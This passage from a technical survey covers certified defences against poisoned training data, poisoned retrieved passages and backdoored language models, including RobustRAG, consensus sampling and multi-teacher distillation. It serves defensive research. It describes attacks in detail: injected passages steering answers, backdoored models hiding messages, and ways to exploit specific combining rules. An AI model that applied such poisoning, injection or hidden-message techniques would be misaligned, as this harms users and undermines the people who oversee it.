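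Ordinary tests of helpfulness may not reveal such an attack on an undefended model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) also poisoned 10% of the pairs in DPO training on HH-RLHF, this time to make models criticise AI when the conversation turned to it. The attack became more successful on both models tested, while their scores on a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness improved. Both models also learned to prefer the attacker's reply in nearly all the poisoned pairs.

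### Feedback that arrives while the model learns

All of these experiments use a fixed dataset. A company that keeps updating a chat model with user feedback faces an attacker who can watch how the model changes and adjust the next poisoned feedback. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) develops a certificate for this situation.

This method treats the attack as a reinforcement learning problem. The state is the model's current parameters, an action is a poisoned example, and the attacker's reward is the damage to the model. At each step, the learner receives a poisoned example with a fixed probability, such as 5%, and a clean one otherwise. The certificate is an upper limit on the long-run average damage that any such attacker can cause. The defender can also choose the learning rate and other training settings to keep this limit low.

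The framework applies to learning algorithms in general, but Bose and colleagues could compute the limit only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. Their test closest to chat training used HelpSteer, a dataset of replies that people scored for qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. A fixed BERT encoder turned each prompt and reply into numbers, and a linear model learned to predict the score from those numbers. The certificate therefore limits errors in the predicted scores but doesn't cover what a chat model would write after training on those scores.

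Voting over shards doesn't easily extend to online training, where users often judge replies that the current model has just written. One early poisoned pair could change those replies, which could then change the preference pairs that honest users create in every shard. The final dataset could differ from the clean one in thousands of places because of one inserted example, far more than a certificate for 20 shards can cover.

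## Retrieved documents: voting over passages when a language model answers

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program fetches documents for each question and a language model answers from them. The poison is in the fetched documents rather than the training data. An attacker might publish a web page with a false answer, which has no effect until someone asks a question that causes the page to be fetched. The best-known certified defense still resembles voting over training shards, because it lets each document influence only one of several separate answers.

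Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* that a single malicious passage can mislead an undefended system. They fetched ten passages per question with Google Search and added one that told the model to give a wrong answer. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about news events, Llama-2-7B gave the attacker's answer 97% of the time.

RobustRAG is designed to defend against an attacker who can add up to k′ passages per question, with any content and at any rank, and who knows the question, the model and every detail of the defense. Since the search returns a fixed number of passages, each added passage pushes out the lowest-ranked honest one. With ten passages and k′ = 1, the top nine honest passages always remain.

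### Answering from one passage at a time

The model answers the question separately from each of ten passages, and replies "I don't know" if the passage doesn't help. A corrupted passage can therefore affect only one of the ten answers.

For multiple-choice questions, a majority vote is enough. Suppose the nine uncorrupted passages give five votes for A and three for B, and one abstains. The corrupted passage can raise B to at most four votes, so A still wins. The lead only has to exceed k′, about half of what the usual margin condition requires, because the count already excludes the uncorrupted passage that the attacker displaced.

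A plain vote over free-text responses would count "Vienna" and "She was born in Vienna" as different answers, so Xiang and colleagues propose two other ways to combine them.

### Keywords that recur

A program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords that appear in at least 30% of the answers, not counting abstentions, or in at least three answers if that is fewer. (The 30% comes from an appendix. The main text gives 20% for short answers.) The model then answers the question again from the remaining keywords alone.

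Suppose someone asks where a composer was born, and the model produces an answer from seven of the nine honest passages. Five of these answers contain "Vienna", and two of those five also contain "Austria". The other two answers are "Salzburg" and "Graz". The corrupted passage yields "Paris". With eight answers the threshold is 2.4, so a word needs at least three mentions to meet it.

| Keyword | Honest answers | Most the attacker can reach | Outcome |
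|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | 5 | 6 | Always kept |
| Austria | 2 | 3 | Attacker decides |
| Salzburg | 1 | 2 | Never kept |
| Graz | 1 | 2 | Never kept |
| Paris | 0 | 1 | Never kept |

The attacker can write anything in the passage, but the final prompt can contain only "Vienna" or "Austria, Vienna". To certify the answer, the defender runs the model on both prompts and checks the replies. Each additional word that the attacker controls doubles the number of prompts, so the procedure stops and reports a score of zero when there are more than 15 such words.

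### Adding up token probabilities

Keywords lose much of the content of a long answer, so the second method builds one reply token by token. At each step, the model computes the probability of every possible next token from each passage separately, and the program adds up each token's probabilities across the passages. One corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total.

If the leading token is ahead by more than a chosen threshold η, the program writes it. Otherwise it writes the token the model would choose without documents, which no poisoned passage can affect directly. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set η to 0, so a token is safe from one corrupted passage if it leads by more than 1. With a smaller lead, the attacker might be able to force any token, and the certificate fails.

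For biographies they also tested η = 4, which gives these possibilities with one corrupted passage:

| Lead of the top token among honest passages | What the program can write |
|---|---|
| More than 5 | Only the top token |
| More than 3, up to 5 | The top token or the no-document token |
| More than 0, up to 3 | Only the no-document token |

In the middle case, the defender follows both branches and recomputes the probabilities for each. This handles the prefix problem that Ghitu and Wicker describe. The search resembles the one Wu and colleagues used to bound rewards in reinforcement learning.

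### The worst score among reachable answers

Both methods give the defender a finite list that includes every reply the attacker could cause. A scoring function compares each reply with a reference answer, and the lowest score is the certified score. The attacker may change the reply's wording but cannot push its score below that level.

For short questions, the score is 1 if the reply contains the reference answer and 0 otherwise, so "Vienna or Paris" would count as correct if the reference answer were "Paris". For biographies, GPT-3.5 grades the reply from 0 to 100 by comparing it with one that GPT-4 wrote from the person's Wikipedia page. The proof covers the list of replies but doesn't show that GPT-3.5 grades them well. Xiang and colleagues note that any other grader, including a person, could replace it.

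The calculation also requires clean passages and the right answer, which an operator doesn't have when a user asks a new question. The certified score therefore measures how robust the system is on a test set, and the operator can't compute it for a live reply.

The printed procedure for keywords seems to miss one case. If only two honest passages produce an answer and the corrupted one makes three, the threshold falls to 0.9 and a word needs only one mention to pass. The attacker can then insert any word, but the procedure considers only words from honest answers. With the 20% setting, this happens with up to four honest answers. The code may handle this case correctly, but if it doesn't, some certified scores for keywords are too high. Such questions may be common, because *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) found that only 26% of the documents retrieved for the same RealtimeQA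 questions contained the answer verbatim.

### Results with one corrupted passage in ten

Xiang and colleagues used 100 questions from RealtimeQA, 100 from Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), and 50 requests for biographies. The table shows their results for Llama-2-7B as percentages of correct answers or grades out of 100.

| Task | Method | No documents | Undefended RAG, clean | RobustRAG, clean | RobustRAG, certified |
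|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, multiple choice | Majority vote | 21.0 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 69.0 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Keywords | 2.0 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 34.0 |
| RealtimeQA, short answers | Probabilities | 2.0 | 61.0 | 61.0 | 31.0 |
| Natural Questions | Keywords | 10.0 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Natural Questions | Probabilities | 10.0 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 36.0 |
| Biographies | Keywords | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 46.4 |
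| Biographies | Probabilities, η = 1 | 19.6 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 38.8 (estimate) |
| Biographies | Probabilities, η = 4 | 19.6 | 71.8 | 62.4 | 41.6 |

For models other than GPT-3.5, the defense lowers accuracy on clean data only slightly when answers are short, but by up to ten points on biographies. GPT-3.5's scores fell more, from 65.4% to 56.4% on short RealtimeQA answers and from 76.6 to 59.4 on biographies.

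The score marked as an estimate isn't a certificate, because the worst possible reply may not have been graded. With η = 1 there were sometimes more than a thousand possible replies, and grading them all would have cost too much, so Xiang and colleagues graded a random sample of 100.

A model that reads no documents is immune to poisoned ones, so the "no documents" column is the baseline for the certified scores. Every certified score for Llama-2 is well above it. Mistral-7B, however, answers 30% of Natural Questions correctly from memory, while its certified accuracy under RobustRAG is 26% using keywords and 29% using probabilities. For biographies, it scores 59.4 without documents and at best 51.2 certified. A defender who cared only about the worst case would therefore do better to turn retrieval off for Mistral-7B on these tasks. But when nobody attacks, RobustRAG answers about twice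 as many Natural Questions correctly as the model does without documents.

Actual attacks did much less damage than the certificates allow for. On short-answer RealtimeQA questions, Mistral's certified accuracy with keywords is 38%, but it answered 72% correctly under the attack that injects instructions. In every test with Mistral and Llama-2, the attacker's answer appeared in at most 15% of replies.

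An attacker who can rewrite existing passages is more dangerous than one who can only add new ones, because rewriting can destroy the most useful passage, while an added passage displaces the lowest-ranked one. Allowing rewriting reduced Mistral's certified accuracy with probabilities from 37% to 23% on RealtimeQA and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions. The guarantee also weakens as more passages are corrupted. With three of ten passages corrupted, multiple-choice accuracy stayed above 50%, but with five no certificate is possible because the honest passages no longer outnumber the corrupted ones.

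### Keeping the documents that agree

Shen and colleagues keep the separate answers but use them only to choose documents. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions. The program then finds the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked documents. The language model receives the whole set, so its final reply can draw on full documents instead of a few keywords.

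The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents, one of which contains injected instructions. GPT-4o graded the replies.

| Task | Defense | Clean | Attack at rank 1 | Attack at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA | None | 77.0 | 49.0 | 64.0 |
| RealtimeQA | RobustRAG, keywords | 71.0 | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| RealtimeQA | ReliabilityRAG | 76.0 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Biographies | None | 81.0 | 65.6 | 9.8 |
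| Biographies | RobustRAG, keywords | 61.2 | 60.4 | 61.4 |
| Biographies | ReliabilityRAG | 80.1 | 77.9 | 79.0 |

The improvement is largest for biographies, but the comparison omits RobustRAG's probability method, which suits long text better. The results are for particular attacks and are not certified.

ReliabilityRAG guarantees that the program keeps exactly the honest documents if the checker makes no mistakes and fewer than half of the documents are malicious. For an imperfect checker, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks towards zero as the number of documents grows, provided at most a fifth are malicious and the checker's error rates are low enough. The proof assumes that errors on different pairs are independent, which seems optimistic because a document worded to fool the checker could fool it on many pairs at once. Shen and colleagues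 tested this with a malicious document that made the model answer "A or B", where A is correct and B is false. The checker rarely marks this answer as contradicting A. The malicious document was kept more often, but accuracy did not fall, because the model usually gave A as its final answer.

For 50 documents, the program draws 20 random pairs, favouring highly ranked documents, and compares the answers from each pair. Shen and colleagues calculate that if malicious documents have 10% of the weight, there is about a 98% probability that at least half of the pairs are clean. The top-ranked document had about that weight in their tests with Mistral on RealtimeQA, yet a malicious document in that position reached the final selection for 61.4% of the questions. Many benign documents don't answer the question and drop out, which leaves the malicious one with a larger share of the weight. At rank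 50, a malicious document reached the final selection for only 0.8% of the questions.

*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is one of two defenses from 2026 that avoid asking the language model about each passage. It turns small combinations of passages into feature vectors and looks for the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the combinations. This requires most combinations to be free of poison. With ten passages taken two at a time, 28 of the 45 pairs are clean if two passages are poisoned, but only 21 if three are. On MS MARCO, another set of search questions, the method answered 71% of questions correctly with a fifth of the passages poisoned, and the attack succeeded 1% of the time. The certificate limits how far poison can move the combined vector, but it doesn't limit how much worse the answer can get, and a small movement might still change a name or a date in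 the answer.

*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate model, then discards the documents that differ most from the majority. The paper proves that only honest documents remain if they are in the majority, resemble one another closely enough and are clearly separated from the poisoned ones. An operator can't check this separation without knowing which documents are poisoned. RobustRAG's proof makes no such assumption about what a malicious passage looks like.

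### Answers that need several passages

All of these methods work with an existing language model, so nobody has to train hundreds of copies. In tests with Mistral, RobustRAG took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG, because ten short prompts take much less time to process than ten long ones.

The more serious drawback appears when no single passage contains the answer. Suppose someone asks where a library's architect was born. One passage names the architect, and another gives the architect's birthplace. A model that reads them separately has to answer "I don't know" both times, even without an attack.

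The defender can put several passages in each group. Groups of three removed the seven-point loss that the probability method caused with Mistral on clean RealtimeQA questions. But ten passages then make only four groups, so one corrupted passage spoils a larger share of the answers and certified accuracy falls. The two passages about the architect may also end up in different groups.

Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and defending each separately. The second question would depend on the answer to the first, so the guarantee would have to cover every architect the attacker could make the model name.

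ReliabilityRAG does let the model read several documents together, but in the experiments it first removed every document that could not answer the question alone, which would discard both passages about the architect. PRA-RAG and RAGSentinel don't require a separate answer from each document, but they favour documents that resemble the majority, so they could still drop the only passage that gives the birthplace.

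## Sampling only what several language models agree on

Voting on whole replies works badly when base models give the same advice in different words. But a model that writes "Wash the sting with soap" probably also gives "Wash the area with soap" a fair probability. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025), Kalai, Kalai and Zamir use these probabilities instead of votes. One model writes a reply, and a program accepts it only if enough of the other models could easily have written it too. If no reply passes, the program abstains from answering.

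Kalai and colleagues address harms that nobody can find by reading the output, such as a security hole in a long program or a message hidden in an ordinary picture (steganography). Their guarantee therefore doesn't require anyone to define or recognise an unsafe output.

### The algorithm

The user chooses the number of models k, the number s that are assumed to be safe, and the maximum number of tries R. Each try has three steps:

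1. Pick one of the k models at random and let it write a reply.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to exactly that reply, by multiplying its token probabilities.
3. Accept the reply with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest values divided by the mean of all k.

If all R tries fail, the program abstains. In the following example, k is 3, s is 2, and model 3 has a backdoor. Real replies have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios between probabilities matter.

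| Reply | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of the two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.025 | 0.03 | 83% |
| Backdoored | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.3 | 0.000001 | 0.1 | 0.001% |

Model 3 proposes the backdoored reply often, but the program almost never accepts it.

### The risk bound

For a reply y, let f(y) be the mean of the probabilities that the k models assign to y, and let g(y) be the mean of the s smallest. Each attempt samples y with probability f(y) and accepts it with probability g(y)/f(y), so it outputs y with probability g(y).

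Now take any s of the models. The mean of the s smallest probabilities can't be larger than the mean of the probabilities these s models give. Adding this up over all unsafe replies shows that one try produces an unsafe reply with at most the average risk of those s models. With R tries, the total is at most R times as large:

risk of an unsafe output ≤ R × average risk of the s safest models.

If R is 10 and each safe model has a risk of 0.0001, the bound is 0.001. It holds whatever the other k − s models do.

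Kalai and colleagues also prove that the algorithm is equivalent to a simpler game. The s safe models write R drafts, and an attacker who controls the other models can choose one of these drafts or force an abstention, but cannot write any text. With ten drafts, the attacker has eleven choices and can therefore convey at most about 3.5 bits of information.

The guarantee doesn't help with prompts on which the safe models themselves tend to fail. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect the method to work better against backdoors than against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety training and often work on many models. The bound also applies to each prompt separately, so if it is 0.001, a user who sends 1,000 prompts could get up to one unsafe reply on average.

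### From corrupted models to poisoned examples

Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. They do not derive a limit on poisoned training examples, but one follows if the k models are trained on disjoint shards. Inserting or deleting k − s examples leaves at least s shards, and so at least s base models, untouched. If every clean base model has at most a 0.0001 probability of giving an unsafe reply to some prompt, the probability of an unsafe reply over ten tries is still at most 0.001.

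With 20 shards and s = 11, this guarantee covers nine changes, the same number as a unanimous vote. It doesn't require deterministic training or fixed sampling seeds, because an unaltered shard still gives the same probability distribution over models. When training is random, the risk in the bound is an average over training runs.

Unlike a voting certificate, which depends only on votes the defender can count, this bound depends on the risk of the clean models. The defender can't measure that risk directly, because some of the available models may have a backdoor that tests miss. A poisoned pretrained model could also raise the risk of every base model.

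*On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) introduced the idea of combining shards with probabilities. Two models are trained on separate halves of the data, so a copyrighted work that appears once can influence only one of them. The combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities. Suppose each model copies a different memorised text half the time and the two otherwise behave identically. The combined model never produces either text, because each text has zero probability under one of the two models.

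This method never abstains, which could be a problem under attack. Vyas and colleagues prove a bound that divides the clean model's risk by the overlap between the two models. A poisoned model could make the overlap tiny, and the bound useless, by giving low probability to almost everything the clean model would write. Limiting the number of tries avoids this because the risk is then multiplied by a fixed factor, R, instead. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) notes that the copyright guarantee also gives no protection against a user who sends many prompts.

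### The price in unanswered questions

Let Z be the probability that a single try succeeds, which equals the sum of g(y) over all possible replies. Z measures how much the models overlap. The program abstains with probability (1 − Z)^R.

Suppose the overlap is 0.95 for each token and multiplies across the reply. The last two columns show how many tries the program needs to answer at least half the time, and the resulting risk bound if each safe model has a risk of 0.0001.

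| Tokens | Z | Abstention with ten tries | Tries to answer half of the time | Risk bound at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.36 | 1% | 2 | 0.0002 |
| 50 | 0.077 | 45% | 9 | 0.0009 |
| 100 | 0.0059 | 94% | 117 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.000035 | 99.96% | about 20,000 | none |

At 200 tokens, the formula gives a bound above 1, which is no guarantee at all.

Multiplying a fixed overlap is a rough approximation. Kalai and colleagues note that small differences in style, such as punctuation habits, can add up over a long text, but that a good language model tends to continue in the style in which the text began. Real overlap may therefore fall more slowly. Still, they report that Vyas and colleagues found little overlap even between language models trained in the same way.

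Poisoned models can reduce the overlap further by assigning near-zero probability to everything the clean models would write. If the safe models are a majority, their own overlap limits this damage. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the program abstains at most 35% of the time when allowed ten tries. Without a safe majority, the attacker can block every answer. With 20 models and s = 5, the risk bound holds even if 15 models are corrupted, but five corrupted models are enough to make the program abstain on every prompt.

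A different acceptance rule wouldn't remove this trade-off. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other way of combining the same probabilities can match theirs on both abstention and the worst-case risk factor. The remaining option is to make the models overlap more. They suggest, for example, having several large models write short hints for a small trusted model, which then writes the answer.

### Tests on pictures and text

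Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random 64-bit strings, where one of three sources hid a secret message. As the theory predicts, the method suppressed long messages more strongly than short ones, because safe sources often produce a one- or two-bit message by chance.

The next experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, a model that generates pictures from tokens. Two of the three sources generated pictures normally, and the third hid an invented 20-digit credit card number in each picture. Picking a source at random would give a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Over 30 prompts, consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of the prompts when allowed one try, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four.

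These figures are weak evidence about separately trained models, because the two normal sources were the same model. The third source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and every other picture a probability of 0, so Z was almost exactly one half and the expected abstention rates were 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results match these rates about as closely as can be expected with 30 prompts.

In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) tested consensus sampling on language models, including some they had trained to give harmful medical advice. The sampling program had up to 20 tries per request.

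| Task | Models (harmful) | s | Requests answered | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 6 (5) | 1 | 89 of 320 | 2 |
| Medical questions | 4 (3) | 1 | 1 of 80 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 4 (1) | 1 | 2 of 80 | 0 |
| Medical questions | 4 (1) | 3 | 78 of 80 | 1 |
| Recognising the intent of a request | 4 (1) | 1 | 326 of 360 | not applicable |

With s = 1, the method answered most requests for short output in a fixed format, but very few medical questions in the tests with four models. Setting s to 3 fixed this when three models were harmless. But those three were trained on the same examples and differed only in random seed, so their outputs probably overlapped far more than those of models trained on disjoint shards would.

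### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It begins with the same R tries but stores every rejected reply. If all the tries fail, it shortlists up to s rejected replies with the highest chances of acceptance. For each one, it adds up the k − s largest probabilities that the models assign to it, then returns the reply with the highest total.

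The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ R × average risk of the safe models + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the reply chosen from the shortlist is unsafe. The paper calls the second term negligible because it shrinks towards zero as R grows. But in the example with 100 tokens and ten tries, (1 − Z)^R is 0.94, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on ρ. Reducing (1 − Z)^R to 0.001 would take more than 1,100 tries, and the first term would then be about 0.12.

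The final selection rule also seems easy to exploit as printed. Suppose 9 of 20 models are corrupted and all give one harmful text a probability of 1. With s = 11 and ten tries, the shortlist has room for every rejected reply, and at least one try has a 99.7% chance of drawing the harmful text. The harmful text's nine largest probabilities add up to 9, while those of an ordinary 100-token reply add up to nearly zero, because even the model that generated it gives it a tiny probability. If all ten tries are rejected, the rule will therefore almost certainly select the harmful text, whereas ordinary consensus sampling would have abstained.

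The experiments used simulated probability distributions based on the outputs of three Qwen models. The table shows the share of requests that ended with a reply from a safe model, an abstention or a reply from an unsafe model. The last share is 100% minus the other two, which are published.

| Setting | Method | Safe model | Abstention | Unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe minority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 71.8% | 7.8% |
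| Unsafe minority | Reliable version | 82.9% | 0% | 17.1% |
| Half unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Half unsafe | Reliable version | 81.5% | 0% | 18.5% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 83.0% | 15.6% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable version | 67.9% | 0% | 32.1% |

The reliable version gives many more answers from safe models, but also about twice as many from unsafe ones, except when half of the models are unsafe, where the increase is smaller. Which method is better depends on how much worse a bad answer is than no answer. The comparison counts answers by the type of model that wrote them, which differs from what the theorem limits, because an unsafe model can write a harmless reply. Consensus sampling accepts such a reply if it is also likely under the safe models.

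### Distilling several teachers into one model

Running many models for every reply takes a lot of computation. In distillation, a developer uses the outputs of one or more teacher models to train a single student model, which can then run alone. Narang and colleagues use distillation to protect a developer who buys training data from several suppliers. They assume that the developer knows which supplier provided each example, and that more suppliers provide data that teaches the wanted skill than data that teaches any single unwanted behaviour. A bad supplier may poison every example it provides, so a certificate that covers only a limited number of poisoned examples would be of little use. A certificate could instead cover a limited number of bad suppliers, but Narang and colleagues do not compute one.

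They train one teacher on each supplier's data, all from the same original model. The teachers then answer the training prompts together, one token at a time, and a fresh copy of the original model learns from these answers. They tested two main ways to combine the teachers' probabilities:

- The minimum rule gives each token the smallest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.
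- The base-relative rule looks at how each teacher's probability differs from the original model's. If all the teachers moved in the same direction, it keeps the smallest move. If they disagree, it returns to the original probability before rescaling.

Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of 0.30, and two teachers give it 0.92 and 0.05. Before rescaling, the minimum rule gives the token 0.05 and the base-relative rule gives it 0.30.

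In the first test, two teachers learned to end every reply with a joke, the wanted skill, and each learned to begin it with a different unwanted word. The student trained with the minimum rule kept the joke in 301 of 320 replies and never used either word. The second test was of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seem unrelated to it. Here the data were number sequences written by a model with a hidden preference for pandas or eagles. With the base-relative rule, the student kept the joke 86% of the time, and its preference for these animals was 0.55 percentage points above the original model's.

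The third test combined recognising the intent of requests with harmful medical advice. The results below are for three harmful teachers and one harmless one.

| Model | Correct intents (of 360) | Harmful medical answers (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 237 | 1 |
| One model trained on all the data | 310 | 34 |
| Average of the teachers' weights | 314 | 29 |
| Teachers with minimum rule | 316 | 13 |
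| Teachers with base-relative rule | 313 | 3 |
| Student of the base-relative rule | 312 | 2 |

The base-relative rule works here even though most teachers are harmful, because a single harmless teacher can block a change. Requiring only three of the four teachers to agree raised the number of harmful answers to 36. A lower requirement can still be useful when one teacher hasn't learned the wanted skill. In a version of the joke test where one of four teachers had never learned to add jokes, the minimum rule produced no jokes in 128 replies, while requiring three teachers to agree produced 104.

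Different wording caused a similar problem. When one teacher introduced its jokes with "Joke:" and the other with "Humor:", the minimum rule kept only 5 of 128. Narang and colleagues then used a separate model to measure how similar continuations were, let similar ones support each other, and kept 111.

The student doesn't always copy its teachers so well. In another medical test with six teachers, harmful answers rose from 5 of 320 for the teachers to 12 for the student, and jokes fell from 251 to 203. The two runs were not fully matched, so distillation may not explain the whole difference.

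Narang and colleagues don't prove a certificate for either rule. Their only formal result is about a different defense, which trains a model to stay close to every teacher. They show that this training averages the teachers' predictions, so the model keeps part of a change that only one teacher made.

The minimum rule does not protect against a teacher that gives every word but one a probability of zero. Suppose a clean teacher gives "Sure" a probability of 1% as the first word, and a poisoned teacher gives it 100%. The smaller value is 1% for "Sure" and zero for every other word, so rescaling raises "Sure" to 100%. Narang and colleagues did not test suppliers who design their data to exploit the rule.

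The base-relative rule is safer if the original model is clean. With two teachers, it takes the median of the original model's and the teachers' probabilities for each token, then rescales the medians to sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for this kind of median, if most of the models are safe, the probability of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. If the original model and the clean teacher each give "Sure" a probability of 1% and overlap by 0.8, the poisoned teacher can't raise that probability above 2.5%. Combining the two papers gives a guarantee for one token at a time, but it doesn't cover the student.

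### Whether a student can keep a certificate

Gupta and Krishna's Soft-DPA, which also trains one final model from an ensemble, has no certificate. A final model trained this way (a student) could have one under stricter conditions. Suppose an ensemble answers a fixed list of trusted prompts by vote, and every answer has a certified radius of at least k. No attack with k changes can then alter any of the answers, so the student's training set stays identical. If the student starts from a fixed model and trains deterministically, it stays identical too. All its replies, including those to new prompts, are then certified against k changes without running the ensemble again. Narang and colleagues do not consider this possibility, but it follows from the standard theorem.

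The student's radius is the smallest radius of any answer in its training set. If 999 answers have a radius of 9 and one has a radius of 2, the student has a radius of 2. A collective certificate that at least 99% of the answers stay the same wouldn't certify the student, because even one changed answer could alter it.

The attacker must also have no control over the prompts. Narang and colleagues reuse the suppliers' own prompts, so an attacker could change the student's training set just by adding a prompt.

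The defender can't discard the answers with small radii either, because poisoning could change which ones are discarded. Suppose the defender keeps answers with a radius of at least 5 and wants to withstand four changes. Each change can raise or lower a radius by one, so an answer with a radius of 6 might fall to 2 and drop out, while one with a radius of 3 might rise to 7 and enter. The selection is safe only if every answer has a radius of 0 or at least 9, and with 20 shards, a radius of 9 requires a nearly unanimous vote.

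These conditions are unrealistic for long replies, since Ghitu and Wicker could certify only the first few tokens of a typical chat reply. The conditions are more realistic for class labels and tool names, but every answer would still need a large enough radius.

A student that tolerates some false labels would make this easier. The defender could use a collective certificate to show that an attack changes at most, say, 500 of the ensemble's labels, then prove that the student's prediction stays the same under any 500 label changes. Mohgaonkar and colleagues have done the second step for some predictions of single models, but only for infinitely wide networks.

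Consensus sampling can't provide this kind of certificate, because its replies are random and poisoned models can influence which ones it accepts. With ten tries, that influence is at most about 3.5 bits per reply, but 10,000 training replies could carry up to about 35,000 bits. Each reply might look harmless, but the replies could still teach a student a hidden preference, as harmless-looking data did in the experiments with pandas and eagles.

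## What a poisoning guarantee for open-ended text can promise

If someone asks a chat model how to disinfect a kitchen counter, many replies would be fine, but none should suggest mixing bleach with ammonia, which gives off a toxic gas. Ghitu and Wicker use this kind of advice to show why a guarantee for free text should not treat every change in the reply as an attack. A developer worried about poisoned training data could promise at least five different things about the reply.

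| Promise | Where it appeared earlier | Who has to specify what | What can go wrong while it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text stays the same | Stability | The developer sets the poisoning budget and the length of text to cover | The original advice was already dangerous |
| The text is not on a list | Validity | Safety experts list the harmful texts | The same advice appears in other words |
| The score stays above a minimum | Worst-case scores for retrieval | The authors of the test choose a scoring rule and reference answers | A detailed, high-scoring reply includes one dangerous step |
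| Harm has at most a stated probability | Consensus sampling | The developer assumes how many models are safe and how often even those cause harm | Among millions of users, a rare reply still hurts someone |
| No reply becomes much more likely | Differential privacy | The developer chooses ε, δ and what counts as one example | The model often gave bad advice before any attack |

### A model that always refuses

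The easiest guarantee to check is that poisoning leaves the output exactly the same, because a program only has to compare two texts. But this guarantee fails even if poisoning changes "wipe the counter" to "wipe the countertop", which no user would mind. This strictness is one reason the stability certificates for chat models covered only a few tokens.

A useless model can also pass the test perfectly. If all 20 base models answer every request with "I can't help with that", the vote is unanimous and the certified radius is 9, the maximum for 20 shards. The stock refusals in Ghitu and Wicker's experiments were stable for the same reason.

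A model that always refuses would also satisfy most of the other promises. A refusal is not on any list of harmful texts. Kalai and colleagues count abstaining as safe by definition, so a program that always abstains has no risk. A model that gives the same reply whatever its training data satisfies differential privacy with an ε of zero. Only the worst-case score rules out constant refusal, and only if refusals score low.

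A certified radius for text means little without a measure of usefulness on the same prompts. For classifiers, that measure is certified accuracy, the share of predictions that are both correct and certified. The equivalent for a chat model would count replies that are both helpful and certified, but someone would have to decide which replies are helpful.

### Listing what must not appear

A list of forbidden texts allows harmless rewording, but it doesn't cover reworded versions of the harmful texts on it. A dangerous sentence with ten places where any of three words would fit has 59,049 versions, even without changes to its structure. As with tools, the radius for the whole list is the smallest radius of any text on it.

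If the base models vote on complete replies, however, the developer does not need to write out every version. Suppose 12 of 20 models give one harmless reply, five give another and three give a third. To make a text with no votes win, the attacker has to move at least six votes to it from the leading reply, which produces a tie at 6. If ties count against the defender, the radius is 5. This radius is the same for every text without votes, so the developer only has to check the three replies that received votes. If the reply with three votes were harmful, the radius would fall to 4.

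This shortcut needs base models that often write identical replies, which becomes less likely as replies get longer. If the models vote token by token instead, each version of the harmful sentence has its own sequence of prefixes, so the developer has to calculate a separate radius for each version.

A list of texts also omits the prompt, which can determine whether a reply is dangerous. "Yes, that is safe" is a good reply to someone who asks about mixing soap and water, but a dangerous one if they ask about mixing bleach and ammonia. The list would therefore have to contain pairs of prompts and replies.

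### What voting adds to a filter

Suppose the developer has a judge, perhaps a person or another model, that recognises every harmful reply in context and that no attacker can influence. A filter that blocks whatever the judge rejects would stop every harmful reply from reaching a user, even if an attacker had written all the training data. The developer would not need to split the data or hold a vote.

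But an attacker could still make the model write something harmful every time, and the filter would then block every reply. Voting can guarantee that the user gets an answer. With the split of 12, 5 and 3, no attack with up to three changes can alter the leading reply, so if the judge approves that reply now, the user will still receive it after such an attack.

With a judge this good, the developer could make even better use of the shards by running the base models in a fixed order and returning the first reply that the judge approves. If 17 of the 20 models currently give an acceptable reply, an attacker has to alter all 17 of their shards to block every acceptable answer. The user therefore gets an acceptable reply after any attack with up to 16 changes, compared with at most nine for a vote.

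The drawback is that the attacker may need only one change to the first model's shard to choose which acceptable reply the user sees. A judge that looks only for harm would let through an advertisement for an expensive cleaner or advice that does nothing, so it would have to recognise useless replies too. Voting requires less from the judge because it protects the content of the leading reply, whatever the attacker wants to replace it with.

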